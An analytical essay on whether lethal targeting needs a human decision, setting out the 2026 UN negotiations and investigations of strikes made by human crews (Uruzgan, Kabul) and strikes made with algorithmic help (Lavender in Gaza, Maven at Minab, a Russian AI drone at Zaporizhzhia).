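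Both of the ICRC's additional rules would exclude the software's strike on the pickup. A profile that requires at least three occupants represents people, and a pickup is a military objective only because of how someone is using it. That use can change before the weapon strikes, as in the ICRC's example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to civilian use. Georgia Hinds, an ICRC legal adviser, also doubts that the weapons could tell which soldiers are wounded or trying to surrender. She says in KCLU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* that the weapons don't understand contextual signals as a human does.

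Under these rules, an autonomous weapon could still attack a tank with four people inside. That makes sense if the main concern is misidentification, but less sense if victims are owed a human decision, since the crew would be owed one too.

The American directive's standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", allows the advance-judgement reading. In a 2018 paper for the expert group, the United States called "appropriate" a flexible term because no fixed level of human judgement suits every weapon and situation. It saw the main issue as whether machines carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* similarly places the duties of distinction and proportionality on the people who use a weapon and doesn't require the weapon itself to make legal determinations.

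On this approach, a commander may have exercised appropriate judgement without seeing the truck if she wants to destroy attackers on the road and has good reason to think the software will attack only them. But the policy doesn't make every such launch lawful, and a commander who doesn't know how often the software is wrong can hardly say that it carries out her intention.

Campaigners want a treaty based on "meaningful human control". Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that people can't meaningfully control, and restrict the rest. This doesn't obviously require a person to approve each strike. Stop Killer Robots says a key part of control is adequately understanding a weapon's effects where it will be used, and a commander could have that understanding before launch.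 On weapons that don't target people, the campaigners and the Pentagon may therefore agree more than their slogans suggest. They still disagree sharply about the pickup, and about whether any such limits should bind governments.

### The negotiations of 2026

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch reports that the text affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement. It also reports that the United States, Russia and others weakened the text by insisting on changes, including the removal of a reference to ethical considerations.

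The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic and unofficial transcript of the session on 3 September, shows delegates disagreeing about what is already law. The chair had deleted one contested paragraph. Some delegations wouldn't accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and he feared "should" would water down existing duties. The American delegate wanted the text to state legal principles accurately and to make clear when something wasn't one. If human judgement is an existing legal duty, it binds every state now, but if it is only good practice, each government can decide how much of it to adopt.

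On the last day the chair also explained which weapons the report covers, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. Coverage depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. The Altius drone can reportedly complete a mission by itself, so it would seem to be covered even if its orders require an operator to choose each target. The chair distinguished a specific group of targets from a class of targets, much as the American directive does, so a weapon that searches for any pickup with three or more occupants counts as autonomous.

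Turkey doesn't think the report requires a person to assess each target. Its delegate said for the record that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and don't require constant, direct human control at every phase. Russia told a later meeting that human control matters for compliance but that states should choose its form, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, which is also an automatic transcript. So the consensus rules out using these weapons without any human judgement, but leaves open whether that judgement has to come at the moment of attack.

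In October the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) gives the vote as 163 in favour and five against: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. The resolution is a recommendation that shows broad support for new rules, but it doesn't show that those 163 states already accept a legal duty to assess every target.

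The parties to the Convention then met in Geneva for its Seventh Review Conference, which ended early on 21 November. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, as Human Rights Watch (2026) reported beforehand. The United States had proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines. The conference agreed on a two-year mandate, under which, according to Anews, a group of governmental experts is to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The mandate doesn't use the word "negotiate" because some delegations objected to it, the conference president said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

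The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, while the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said that a binding treaty was still possible. Since the Convention works by consensus, any one of its parties can block such a treaty. Countries frustrated by the same procedure over landmines negotiated their own treaty outside it, the Ottawa Convention of 1997. Countries could do so again, but a treaty binds only the states that join it, and the governments that voted no in October include some of those most likely to use the weapons.

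## What investigations show about strikes decided by human crews

Requiring a person to judge each target protects civilians only if that person notices the relevant evidence and acts on it. Governments rarely publish enough about a strike for outsiders to check whether this happened. But after American forces killed civilians in Uruzgan in 2010 and in Kabul in 2021, investigators examined the evidence and questioned the people involved, and the military released at least part of their findings.

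### Uruzgan, February 2010

In the early hours of 21 February 2010, American special forces and Afghan soldiers flew to the village of Khod, in southern Afghanistan. Some distance away, three vehicles carrying more than 30 civilians were crossing the mountains. The geographer Derek Gregory reconstructs their journey in Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*. The passengers included men hoping to find work in Iran, students returning to university, and parents taking children to see relatives. They travelled together because they feared the Taliban in the area.

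A Predator drone followed the three vehicles for hours. Its pilot and sensor operator sat at an air base in Nevada, while analysts known as screeners watched the same video in Florida. The pilot spoke by radio to an air controller with the special forces, who kept their commander informed. Intercepted messages described insurgents massing to attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). Everyone involved therefore already had an explanation for why the vehicles were driving in the dark.

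That explanation persisted despite much contrary evidence, as a transcript of the crew's talk shows. In the passage Harper's Magazine (2017) printed, the pilot asks whether an object is a rifle, and the sensor operator can't tell. When the screeners reported a child, members of the crew doubted it, and one complained that the screeners were quicker to identify children than rifles. The pilot later told the air controller about two possible children. The controller asked whether they were toddlers or teenagers, and the crew settled on adolescents. He replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous, though nobody had established that either child had one.

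The ground commander waited several hours, then cleared two Army helicopters to fire because he believed the vehicles were trying to outflank his men. The attack killed up to 23 people and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). It ended after survivors in brightly coloured clothes waved at the aircraft. Crewed helicopters fired the missiles, so this wasn't a purely remote strike, but a crew in Nevada did much of the work of deciding what the vehicles were.

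Several people could have stopped the strike. The Predator crew could have passed on the screeners' doubts in full, but the investigator, Major General Timothy McHale, found that they ignored or downplayed signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. Staff at command posts in Afghanistan could have told the commander that the vehicles were no threat, but they didn't analyse the evidence properly or get it to him. The commander could have kept waiting, but he had no clear idea of who was in the vehicles, where they were or which way they were heading.

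McHale thought the crew's "desire to go kinetic" (to use lethal force) had skewed their reports. One of his investigators counted 19 passages in the transcript where the crew seemed inclined to confirm the vehicles as a good target, and 13 where they altered the screeners' assessments to fit. Their squadron commander protested that such talk stayed on the intercom, and that the air controller had been leaning towards a strike before the crew arrived. Gregory sees merit in both accounts. On his reading, people on the ground and in other aircraft had already decided what the vehicles were, and the Predator crew joined in enthusiastically.

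General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the war, reprimanded four officers and admonished two more. The Predator crew belonged to the Air Force, so McHale, who was investigating for the Army, could fault their conduct but not recommend discipline. McChrystal asked the Air Force to look into it. The US Air Force (2010) acknowledged "discrepancies" in communication, experience and decision-making among both ground and air units, which spreads the fault over much the same long chain of people as in the invented pickup strike.

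The Uruzgan strike is a difficult case for anyone who values a human decision for its own sake. The people involved had hours to think, and someone did notice the children. The screeners' role resembled that of decision-support software, in that they offered a reading of the video that others could accept or reject. The people with the power to reject it made the outcome worse. A defender of human control can fairly answer that the screeners were human too, and that the remedy is to give their doubts more weight. But that remedy depends on a better procedure, which requiring a person to decide does not by itself provide.

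### Kabul, 29 August 2021

The Kabul strike came three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and many Afghans at the city's airport. Two days before the evacuation deadline, American forces expected another attack. They followed a white Toyota Corolla for about eight hours, decided that its driver was an Islamic State fighter with explosives, and fired a missile from a drone after he parked at his family's home.

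The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The missile killed him, three of his children, a cousin and five younger children aged two to seven, according to the list of names from the Center for Civilians in Conflict.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and blamed "execution errors", communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's account of his briefing, Ahmadi stopped at a suspected Islamic State location and someone handed over a computer bag. The airport bomber had used a computer bag, so the people watching took the exchange as a sign of another attack. Said thought the intelligence was probably sound and the mistake was linking it to this car.

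Someone could have challenged that match at the first suspicious stop, but the team running the strike was following several vehicles and threats at once and had nobody on the ground to ask. The team could also have questioned the significance of the bag, since plenty of people carry computer bags, but by then it had a theory that the bag fitted. Eight hours of watching doesn't seem to have helped much, and it may have given the team more innocent behaviour to misread.

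The last chance came two minutes before launch, when the video contained evidence of a child at the house. The strike team missed it, and Said's reviewers found it later. "I had the luxury of time to review that data over weeks," Said told reporters, according to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*. The strike team had only hours. His reviewers also knew that children had died there, which makes a small figure much easier to spot. Said recommended giving someone in the room the job of questioning the team's assumptions before a strike, so he evidently didn't think having many people watching was enough.

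The Pentagon's investigator of the Kabul drone strike interviewed 29 people and found no breach of the law of war and no criminal negligence, according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). He called the strike "an honest mistake" when speaking to Stars and Stripes (2021) and other reporters. In Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021), he describes "an aggregate process breakdown, in which many people are involved," and does not single anyone out. The military held nobody accountable, a decision that PBS NewsHour discussed with Larry Lewis, a researcher who had advised the Pentagon on civilian harm for more than a decade.

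Outsiders can't check much of this, because the full report is classified and the public version is a one-page summary (The Intercept, 2021). Said also warned against drawing conclusions about other drone strikes from one that a small team had carried out in a hurry and under threat. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* disputes this, arguing that his own account raises deep questions about the whole programme's methods. The critics have a point, because the Uruzgan strike went wrong in a similar way 11 years earlier, with different people and a different threat. But two notorious strikes aren't enough to establish how common the pattern is. The military first defended the Kabul strike as a success and admitted the mistake only after journalists had traced Ahmadi's day.

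Both cases also bear on how reassuring it is to find that a strike was lawful. Holder (2022) uses Uruzgan to criticise the assumptions that protecting civilians mainly means reducing violations of the law, and that civilian deaths are regrettable but acceptable when the attack was lawful. The Kabul strike killed ten people, and the official inquiry found nothing unlawful. If human judgement has a value beyond legal compliance, cases like these should show it, but neither does.

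No published test has run targeting software on the Uruzgan or Kabul video under the same conditions, so these cases don't show that software would have done better. A program that labelled people by size might have kept identifying the two children in the Uruzgan video after the crew had dismissed the sightings. But in Kabul, a program that scored cars by model and by the addresses they visited could have flagged Ahmadi before anyone saw a bag.

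### How often people get it wrong

Lewis has probably done more than anyone else to count such mistakes. He works at CNA, a research organisation that advises the American military, and had access to classified records. Law in Action's *Civilian Deaths from Drone Strikes* reports his best-known finding, that drone strikes in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011 were about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as strikes by crewed aircraft.

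The finding surprised people who had heard officials praise the precision of drones, but the tenfold difference is only in the chance that an attack harms any civilians. When an attack did harm civilians, both kinds of aircraft caused about the same number of casualties, according to the passage of Lewis's study that Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder* quotes. Drones released only about 5% of the coalition's bombs and missiles in those years. If they carried out roughly the same share of attacks, crewed aircraft would still have caused more of the incidents that harmed civilians.

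The study is classified and only its summary is public, as Just Security pointed out, so outsiders cannot check how many incidents the ratio is based on or whether the two kinds of aircraft had similar missions. Drones may have been used more often against individuals living among civilians, or their crews may have had less training in avoiding civilian harm. A comparison by aircraft can also hide who made the mistake. The Uruzgan strike happened just before the period Lewis studied, but a count by the aircraft that fired would have attributed it to crewed helicopters.

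In any case, people selected the targets on both sides of this comparison. It can't show whether software would choose better than either crew, but it does show that human judgement isn't a fixed quantity. Lewis and Vavrichek (2016), in *Drone Strikes in Pakistan*, conclude that what protects civilians is the whole process around a strike, from training to the analysis of past errors, rather than the type of aircraft. Their figures for the American drone campaign in Pakistan fit that conclusion. They show the share of strikes that killed civilians, according to two organisations that kept count:

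| Period | Bureau of Investigative Journalism | New America Foundation, with people of unknown status counted as civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2008 | 64% | 70% |
| 2008–09 | 34% | 32% |
| 2010–13 | about 13% | about 14% |

People chose the targets and drones fired the missiles throughout, yet the rate fell by about four-fifths. We can't tell from the figures alone how much of the improvement came from more careful crews and how much from different targets or smaller weapons. The counts also depend on how people of unknown status are classified. Over the whole campaign, New America's data put civilians at 20% of the dead if those people count as civilians, and 9% if only confirmed civilians do. The first method fits the law of war better, because a person whose status is in doubt must be presumed a civilian.

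Lewis's other main finding, in Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis' *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), was that misidentification was the primary cause of civilian deaths in Afghanistan. American commanders there had assumed that their forces usually hit a real enemy and harmed people nearby. Lewis and Ilachinski later attributed about half of the Afghan incidents to misidentification in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022). The invented farm workers have many real counterparts. Soldiers and aircrews attacked Afghans whose farming tools they had mistaken for weapons, and others who seemed to be planting bombs but were digging drainage ditches.

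Some mistakes of this kind come from misreading what people are doing, as in Uruzgan. Others come from linking good intelligence to the wrong person or vehicle, which is how Said explained the Kabul strike. A more accurate missile would not prevent either kind of mistake, because the target itself is wrong.

The "half" is a share of incidents, not deaths, and it covers ground forces as well as aircraft. The roughly 2,000 incidents that CNA has studied, which writers sometimes quote alongside it, as Lawfare does, also include other wars, such as Iraq, Syria and Yemen. The true share may be higher, because for a time the American military counted misidentified civilians in Afghanistan as dead enemies. It also often assessed strikes only from the air, so a mistake that nobody on the ground uncovered could be recorded as a success.

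Commanders reduced civilian harm once they understood its causes. From 2009 they tracked incidents systematically, changed the orders on air strikes and checkpoints, and told forces to take more time when they could. Civilian harm fell by 20% within a year, according to Lewis and Ilachinski. Anyone who claims that software outperforms human crews therefore needs to specify which crews, because those of 2008 would be much easier to outperform than those of 2012.

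### Strikes that people called off

These figures count only the attacks that went ahead. If human judgement saves lives by holding fire, most of its successes are missing.

Lewis and Ilachinski describe a case in which the crew of an attack helicopter saw two people digging in a road that military convoys often used and thought they might be laying a bomb. Nothing required an immediate attack, so the crew moved to look from another angle. They then saw clearly that the two were children and didn't fire. Other Afghans died because they were digging, but these two survived because the crew had time and a second vantage point, and was willing to use both.

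The helicopter crew acted out of doubt rather than mercy. They checked a fact and discovered that they had no lawful target, whereas Robert Graves declined to shoot a bathing soldier whom he could lawfully have killed. A well-designed program might do what the crew did, and Lewis and Ilachinski suggest that software could pause an attack when it detects certain risks. The case is good evidence for what they call tactical patience, but weaker evidence that a human has to exercise it.

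A strike can also go ahead despite the pilots' doubts. In September 2009, near Kunduz in northern Afghanistan, a German commander ordered two American fighter jets to bomb a pair of fuel tankers that the Taliban had hijacked. The tankers had stuck on a sandbank, and villagers had come to siphon off the fuel. When the pilots saw the crowd, they were reluctant to strike and proposed a show of force to scatter people instead. The commander overruled them. According to Gregory, he declared that he had troops in contact with the enemy, although his garrison was 10 kilometres away and no other coalition forces were nearby. Estimates of the number of civilians killed range from 60 to more than 140.

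Those pilots came closer than anyone else in Uruzgan to the kind of operator defenders of human control have in mind. They looked at the people below, doubted that they should kill them and suggested an alternative. But they depended on someone else for the facts about the threat. Once he had declared an emergency, refusing meant risking the lives of soldiers who, as far as the pilots knew, might be under attack. A crew's freedom to refuse protects the people on the ground much less if a superior can persuade the crew to fire.

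Nobody outside the armed forces knows whether Kunduz or the road with the digging children is more typical. A mistaken strike leaves bodies, grieving relatives and sometimes an inquiry, whereas a crew that waits and sees a child may leave only a line in a log. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two units each carry out five mistaken strikes in a year, but the first also turned down 50 bad targets and the second turned down none. They would look identical in the published statistics, though replacing the first unit's judgement with software could be a disaster. To tell them apart, we would need the proposals that each unit rejected, and some way of finding out who was really in the trucks it spared. (Some of them would have been attackers, who may have gone on to kill people.)

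### Distress among drone crews

Some people take the suffering of crews who carry out strikes as further evidence of human judgement. They argue that operators who are haunted by a killing must have understood what it meant, which no software could do. Studies of American crews have found such distress, though less than the popular image of the traumatised drone pilot suggests.

Jean Otto and Bryant Webber (2013) compared the medical records of 709 Air Force drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft who had deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan. Between late 2003 and 2011, doctors recorded new mental health problems in the drone pilots at a rate of 25.0 per 1,000 person-years, against 15.9 for the others. After adjusting for age, time in service, deployments and earlier problems, the rate for drone pilots was 1.1 times as high (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 1.5), which is not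 a clear difference. The study didn't cover sensor operators or video analysts, who also watch people die.

Medical records probably miss some cases, because a pilot who seeks help may worry about losing permission to fly. Wayne Chappelle and colleagues (2014) therefore asked crews directly. Of 1,084 drone operators, 4.3% reported symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with under 1% in operators' medical records and 10–18% in other studies of troops returning from deployment. In another survey article that year, Chappelle's team found high levels of general distress in about 11% of 1,094 aircrew. These crews complained most about too few staff, extra duties, rotating shifts and long hours. Only about half of those invited replied, and the answers could be skewed in either direction.

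None of these studies measured moral injury. Seeing something horrible can cause post-traumatic stress, whoever was to blame for it, and exhaustion from night shifts isn't evidence of a troubled conscience. So we can't tell from the rates how many operators suffered because they judged a strike to be wrong.

Even genuine guilt would be uncertain evidence. It shows that someone can recognise a moral wrong, which matters for Skerker, Purves and Jenkins's argument that only a being able to appreciate the value of life may target soldiers. But people usually feel guilt after the missile has landed, and they may feel it over a blameless mistake or not feel it over a culpable one. When the Predator crew in Uruzgan realised that there were women and children among the survivors, they told one another that there had been no way to tell. They may have been deeply shaken, but they may also have been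 trying not to think about the fact that the screeners had told them about children hours before.

Distress would be better evidence that operators exercise judgement if those who feel it were also the ones who ask for another look or refuse to strike. None of the three studies followed operators' decisions, so we don't know whether this is the case. Distress could even impair judgement, because an operator worn down by earlier killings may become numb, or may hesitate when an attacker is about to reach a checkpoint.

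The crew is harmed either way, which supports Riesen's argument for using machines to spare them. How strongly it does so depends on what the crew's involvement achieves. An operator's distress might be acceptable if the same sensitivity leads her to spare the farm workers. If she would fire again on the same evidence, her distress has not protected the people in the truck.

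## What investigations show about strikes selected with algorithms

The public record is poorer for strikes selected partly by software than for the Uruzgan or Kabul strikes. No government has released a full investigation of a strike in which software helped select the target. Most of the evidence comes from anonymous insiders or from officials of a country at war.

Software did a different job in each case below. In Gaza, it reportedly proposed people for soldiers to approve. In the Iranian town of Minab, it helped staff work quickly through a list of targets that included a school. In the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, a drone reportedly picked its own aim point at a petrol station that people had chosen.

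### Gaza: a score for each person

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation called *Lavender* in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. His sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. They described an AI decision-support system, Lavender, that worked roughly like this:

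1. Developers gave the program data about known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad.
2. The program learned which features these people shared, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones or addresses.
3. It looked for the same features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's roughly 2.2 million people, and gave each person a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.
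4. Officers set a threshold, and everyone above it became a potential target.

At its peak the list held about 37,000 names. Its length depended on the threshold for inclusion and on what counted as a Hamas operative. One officer said that when the army used a broader definition, the program started flagging police officers and civil defence workers.

According to the officers, about two weeks into the war staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found that about 90% were linked to Hamas. The army then let units treat the list much like an order, without having to examine the data behind each name. If the 10% error rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. That is about one in 600 of Gaza's inhabitants, so a classifier can classify nearly every civilian correctly and still mark thousands of them for attack.

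The true error rate may have been higher. The people checking the sample looked for a link to Hamas, which isn't the legal test for attacking someone. An officer who had worked with the data scientists said that the training data included civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. If the checkers used the same loose definition, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct result.

Formally, a person approved each target. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each, approved dozens a day, and added nothing except a stamp of approval. The main check was whether the target was a man, since the armed wings had no women. At 20 seconds each, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks.

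This check would catch cases where the software had marked a woman, but not the mistakes the officers described as typical. Lavender sometimes marked a man who shared a name and nickname with a militant. It also relied on phones, and a militant might have given his old phone to his son, his brother or a stranger. An analyst with half an hour and some recent calls to listen to might well have noticed. More judgement would probably have saved some of the people Lavender misidentified. The army had reason to know this judgement was needed, because it had checked a sample and found how often the list was wrong.

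The lack of time resulted from a human decision. Before the war, the officers said, the army had bombed only senior militants in their homes and had checked each of them at length. It then decided to target militants of every rank in their homes, which gave analysts far more names than they could check as thoroughly.

A separate program, Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked man entered his family home. Hours could pass between the alert and the bombing, and the officers said that often nobody checked whether he was still there. Some strikes killed a family after the man had left, even though the alert had been correct when it was sent.

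Many of the other deaths would have happened even with better identification. Two of the officers said that in the early weeks the army permitted strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. Suppose ten strikes each kill 15 bystanders, and Lavender was right about nine of the ten men. The nine correct strikes kill 135 civilians, and the mistaken one kills 16, including the man himself. Even a perfectly accurate Lavender would not have prevented the 135 deaths, because people had decided beforehand to accept them. Real strikes may have killed fewer civilians, because the army's figure was a maximum.

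The Israeli army rejected Abraham's account, saying it doesn't use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target independently. The army's rules may well require that, even if the officers are right about what happened in practice. The denial that any such system exists is harder to accept, because in a 2023 university lecture a commander in the signals-intelligence Unit 8200 had described a machine-learning tool for finding people who resembled known militants. His lecture doesn't confirm the 20 seconds or the 90%, for which the officers are the only source.

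One of them told Abraham that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The machine "did it coldly", he said, and that made it easier. Heller could cite his trust in the mechanism in favour of software, and Renic and Schwarz could cite the ease he described against it.

### Minab: an old entry in a database

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, American forces hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) cites Iranian officials who put the death toll above 175.

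This strike used a Tomahawk cruise missile rather than a drone, and people approved it. But the target went through much the same stages as the pickup did, with software used in the middle stages.

The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. A wall built sometime between 2013 and 2016 separated the school from the compound, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). A 2018 image showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The American targeting data still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

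Staff fed this entry into the Maven Smart System along with other potential targets, and the school was among the targets recommended for the first day. Maven, made by the American company Palantir, combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps staff plan and coordinate attacks. It isn't publicly known whether its AI ranked the school highly or simply processed an entry that people had already marked as important. Either way, people originally chose the site years earlier, when it may really have been a military compound.

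The facts needed to correct the entry were easy to find, since the school in Minab operated openly and had its own website. One American analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 and recorded them, according to a Bloomberg report that the Los Angeles Times cites. But the analyst's system was not connected to the main military intelligence database, so the people preparing the strike apparently never saw the note. In Uruzgan, by contrast, the crew heard the screeners' warning and played it down.

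Officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished investigation described several other causes to the Los Angeles Times:

- The administration wanted an overwhelming first attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or over 40 an hour. This left little time to finalise each target.
- Staff had once needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets. With Maven, they did much of that work in several minutes.
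- Some people at Central Command, which carried out the strike, expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials couldn't explain why.
- The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff by roughly 90%. Central Command's team went from ten people to one.

Nobody from the civilian-harm team reviewed the school, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve the team in planning. Such reviews had been routine in recent years, though never compulsory, and the officials weren't sure that one would have raised questions about the site. The Pentagon had cut much of the staff that the Biden administration built up in response to the mistaken Kabul strike.

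A Palantir spokesperson said that the company isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. However, a person familiar with the work said that after the strike Palantir gave Maven a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and that this function had already caught some anomalies.

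The new function suggests that the check some staff had expected was technically possible. It might still have missed the school if it had no access to the 2019 note. The staff's mistake also differed slightly from ordinary automation bias, because they don't seem to have accepted a wrong result from Maven. They assumed that it had checked whether the building was a school.

More human review would probably have changed the outcome if it had included a look at a recent satellite image. The school was a fixed target and no attack was seconds away, so the case for checking again was stronger than in Kabul. But having another officer approve the same entry under the same deadline would have added very little, because the old classification would have looked just as convincing to them.

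People have made this kind of mistake without AI. In May 1999 American bombers killed three people at the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which intelligence staff had mistaken for a Yugoslav arms agency. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that the databases meant to prevent such errors didn't contain the embassy's new location. An intelligence officer had doubts about the target, but the strike went ahead. So Maven can't have introduced the problem of outdated data, though it may have made it worse by letting staff process many more entries a day.

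A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September 2026 that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime by striking a school in Minab. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the school was the intended point of impact and was not hit by a stray missile or during an attack on the compound next door. The Business Times' *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission mainly faulted American forces for failing to update their databases and to confirm that the building was military. The mission found that they knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly.

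That finding is hard to apply to individuals if, as the leaked account suggests, nobody preparing the strike knew about the school, and it makes more sense as a judgement on the institution. A force that attacks 1,000 places using records it knows may be old has accepted that some of those records will be wrong, much as the officials in the pickup case accepted an error rate. The mission isn't a court, though, and the White House and the State Department rejected its report. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, had told Congress in May that the case was complex because the school was on an active cruise-missile base. The UN experts found no evidence of military use of the school.

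The Pentagon's report might settle some of this. Its investigation began in March, and officials say it has been nearly complete for months. In October, Pentagon leaders were planning to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. In early December 2026 there was no sign that it had been published. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to a congressional committee within 30 days of completion, but the bill would have little effect while the Pentagon says the investigation is still going on.

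The account of what happened inside Central Command currently relies on anonymous sources. They may be right about Maven and the staff cuts, but insiders can also find it easier to blame software and a politician's budget than their colleagues. The public evidence that someone failed to check the site is much stronger than the evidence about how much AI contributed.

### Zaporizhzhia: a drone that chose its aim point

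On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a mass-produced attack drone with fixed wings, exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. It killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The New York Times investigated with the help of Ukrainian officers and forensic experts. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) summarises how they think the drone worked:

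1. An operator programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station.
2. It could stay on course by using terrain images stored on board.
3. Near the station, it picked its final target from the kinds of object that its developers had trained it to recognise, such as propane tanks.

The drone never reached the tanks. It failed to clear an apartment building on the way, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. So the three people died because of a failure in flight, not because software mistook them for a target. Such a failure can also happen to a drone with a human pilot or to a cruise missile following a programmed route.

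The two functions may not have been fully separate. If the software had already picked a tank and was steering straight towards it, that choice could have put the building in the drone's path. A pilot with a working video link might have seen the wall and flown around it. That would have taken flying skill, but the moral question is whether anyone should have been attacking the petrol station.

The operators chose the petrol station, which was in a city, and they could have known that civilians would be there or in the flats nearby. If the drone had worked perfectly, it might have blown up a propane tank at the station and perhaps killed more people. A pilot watching in the last seconds could have seen people and turned away, but only if their presence counted as a reason to stop. Whoever programmed the attack had already decided to go ahead without finding out who would be there. If the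 station wasn't a lawful target, or if the expected civilian deaths were excessive, the person who chose it was the one who needed to judge better.

Whether the drone was an autonomous weapon is also debatable. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. If the target was the station, however, an operator had selected it and the software only chose where to hit, which could make the drone semi-autonomous under the American definition. If the target was the propane tank, the drone selected it. The answer would be clearer if investigators knew whether the drone would have attacked the nearest tanks elsewhere had it found none at the station.

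The Ukrainian experts had good reasons to think nobody was steering the drones. Those they examined had cameras but no antennas for a link to an operator, and none of the roughly six aircraft in the group was transmitting radio signals. Neither fact shows that software chose a target, because a drone can also fly to fixed coordinates in radio silence. The experts based that claim on code from an unencrypted Nvidia minicomputer, which they said listed the kinds of object the drone would recognise and attack.

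Reporters saw and photographed the minicomputers from two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people doesn't appear in the New York Times article. The interpretation of the code also comes from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, gives much the same account, but it also relies on the New York Times, so it isn't independent confirmation.

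People in Zaporizhzhia believe the drones are programmed to target propane tanks, so they have put plastic sheeting at odd angles around the tanks to confuse image recognition. They have also put up about 240 miles of netting against drones. A human pilot would probably still recognise a tank behind the sheeting. The sheeting may protect the tanks, but nobody outside the Russian programme knows what a drone does when it can't find its target.

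Ukraine is testing such weapons too. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told the New York Times that the country had recently tried a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Tom's Hardware reports that he also said Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. If so, autonomous attacks had killed people well before July 2026, but the victims were soldiers and no public investigation has examined their deaths.

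### Steering after the pilot has chosen

According to Meduza, armies in this war have so far used drones with machine vision on a large scale only in the final stage of an attack, after an operator has chosen the target. The pilot flies the drone by video and marks, say, a truck on the screen. Software then tracks the truck and steers the drone towards it, even if jamming or low altitude cuts the radio link.

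This is still a remotely piloted strike, because a person selected the truck. The software flies only the last part of the route, where many drones fail. In a 2025 report for her institute, Bondar estimated that autonomous navigation raised the share of Ukrainian attack drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At those rates, the average number of drones needed for one hit falls from 5–10 to fewer than 1.5.

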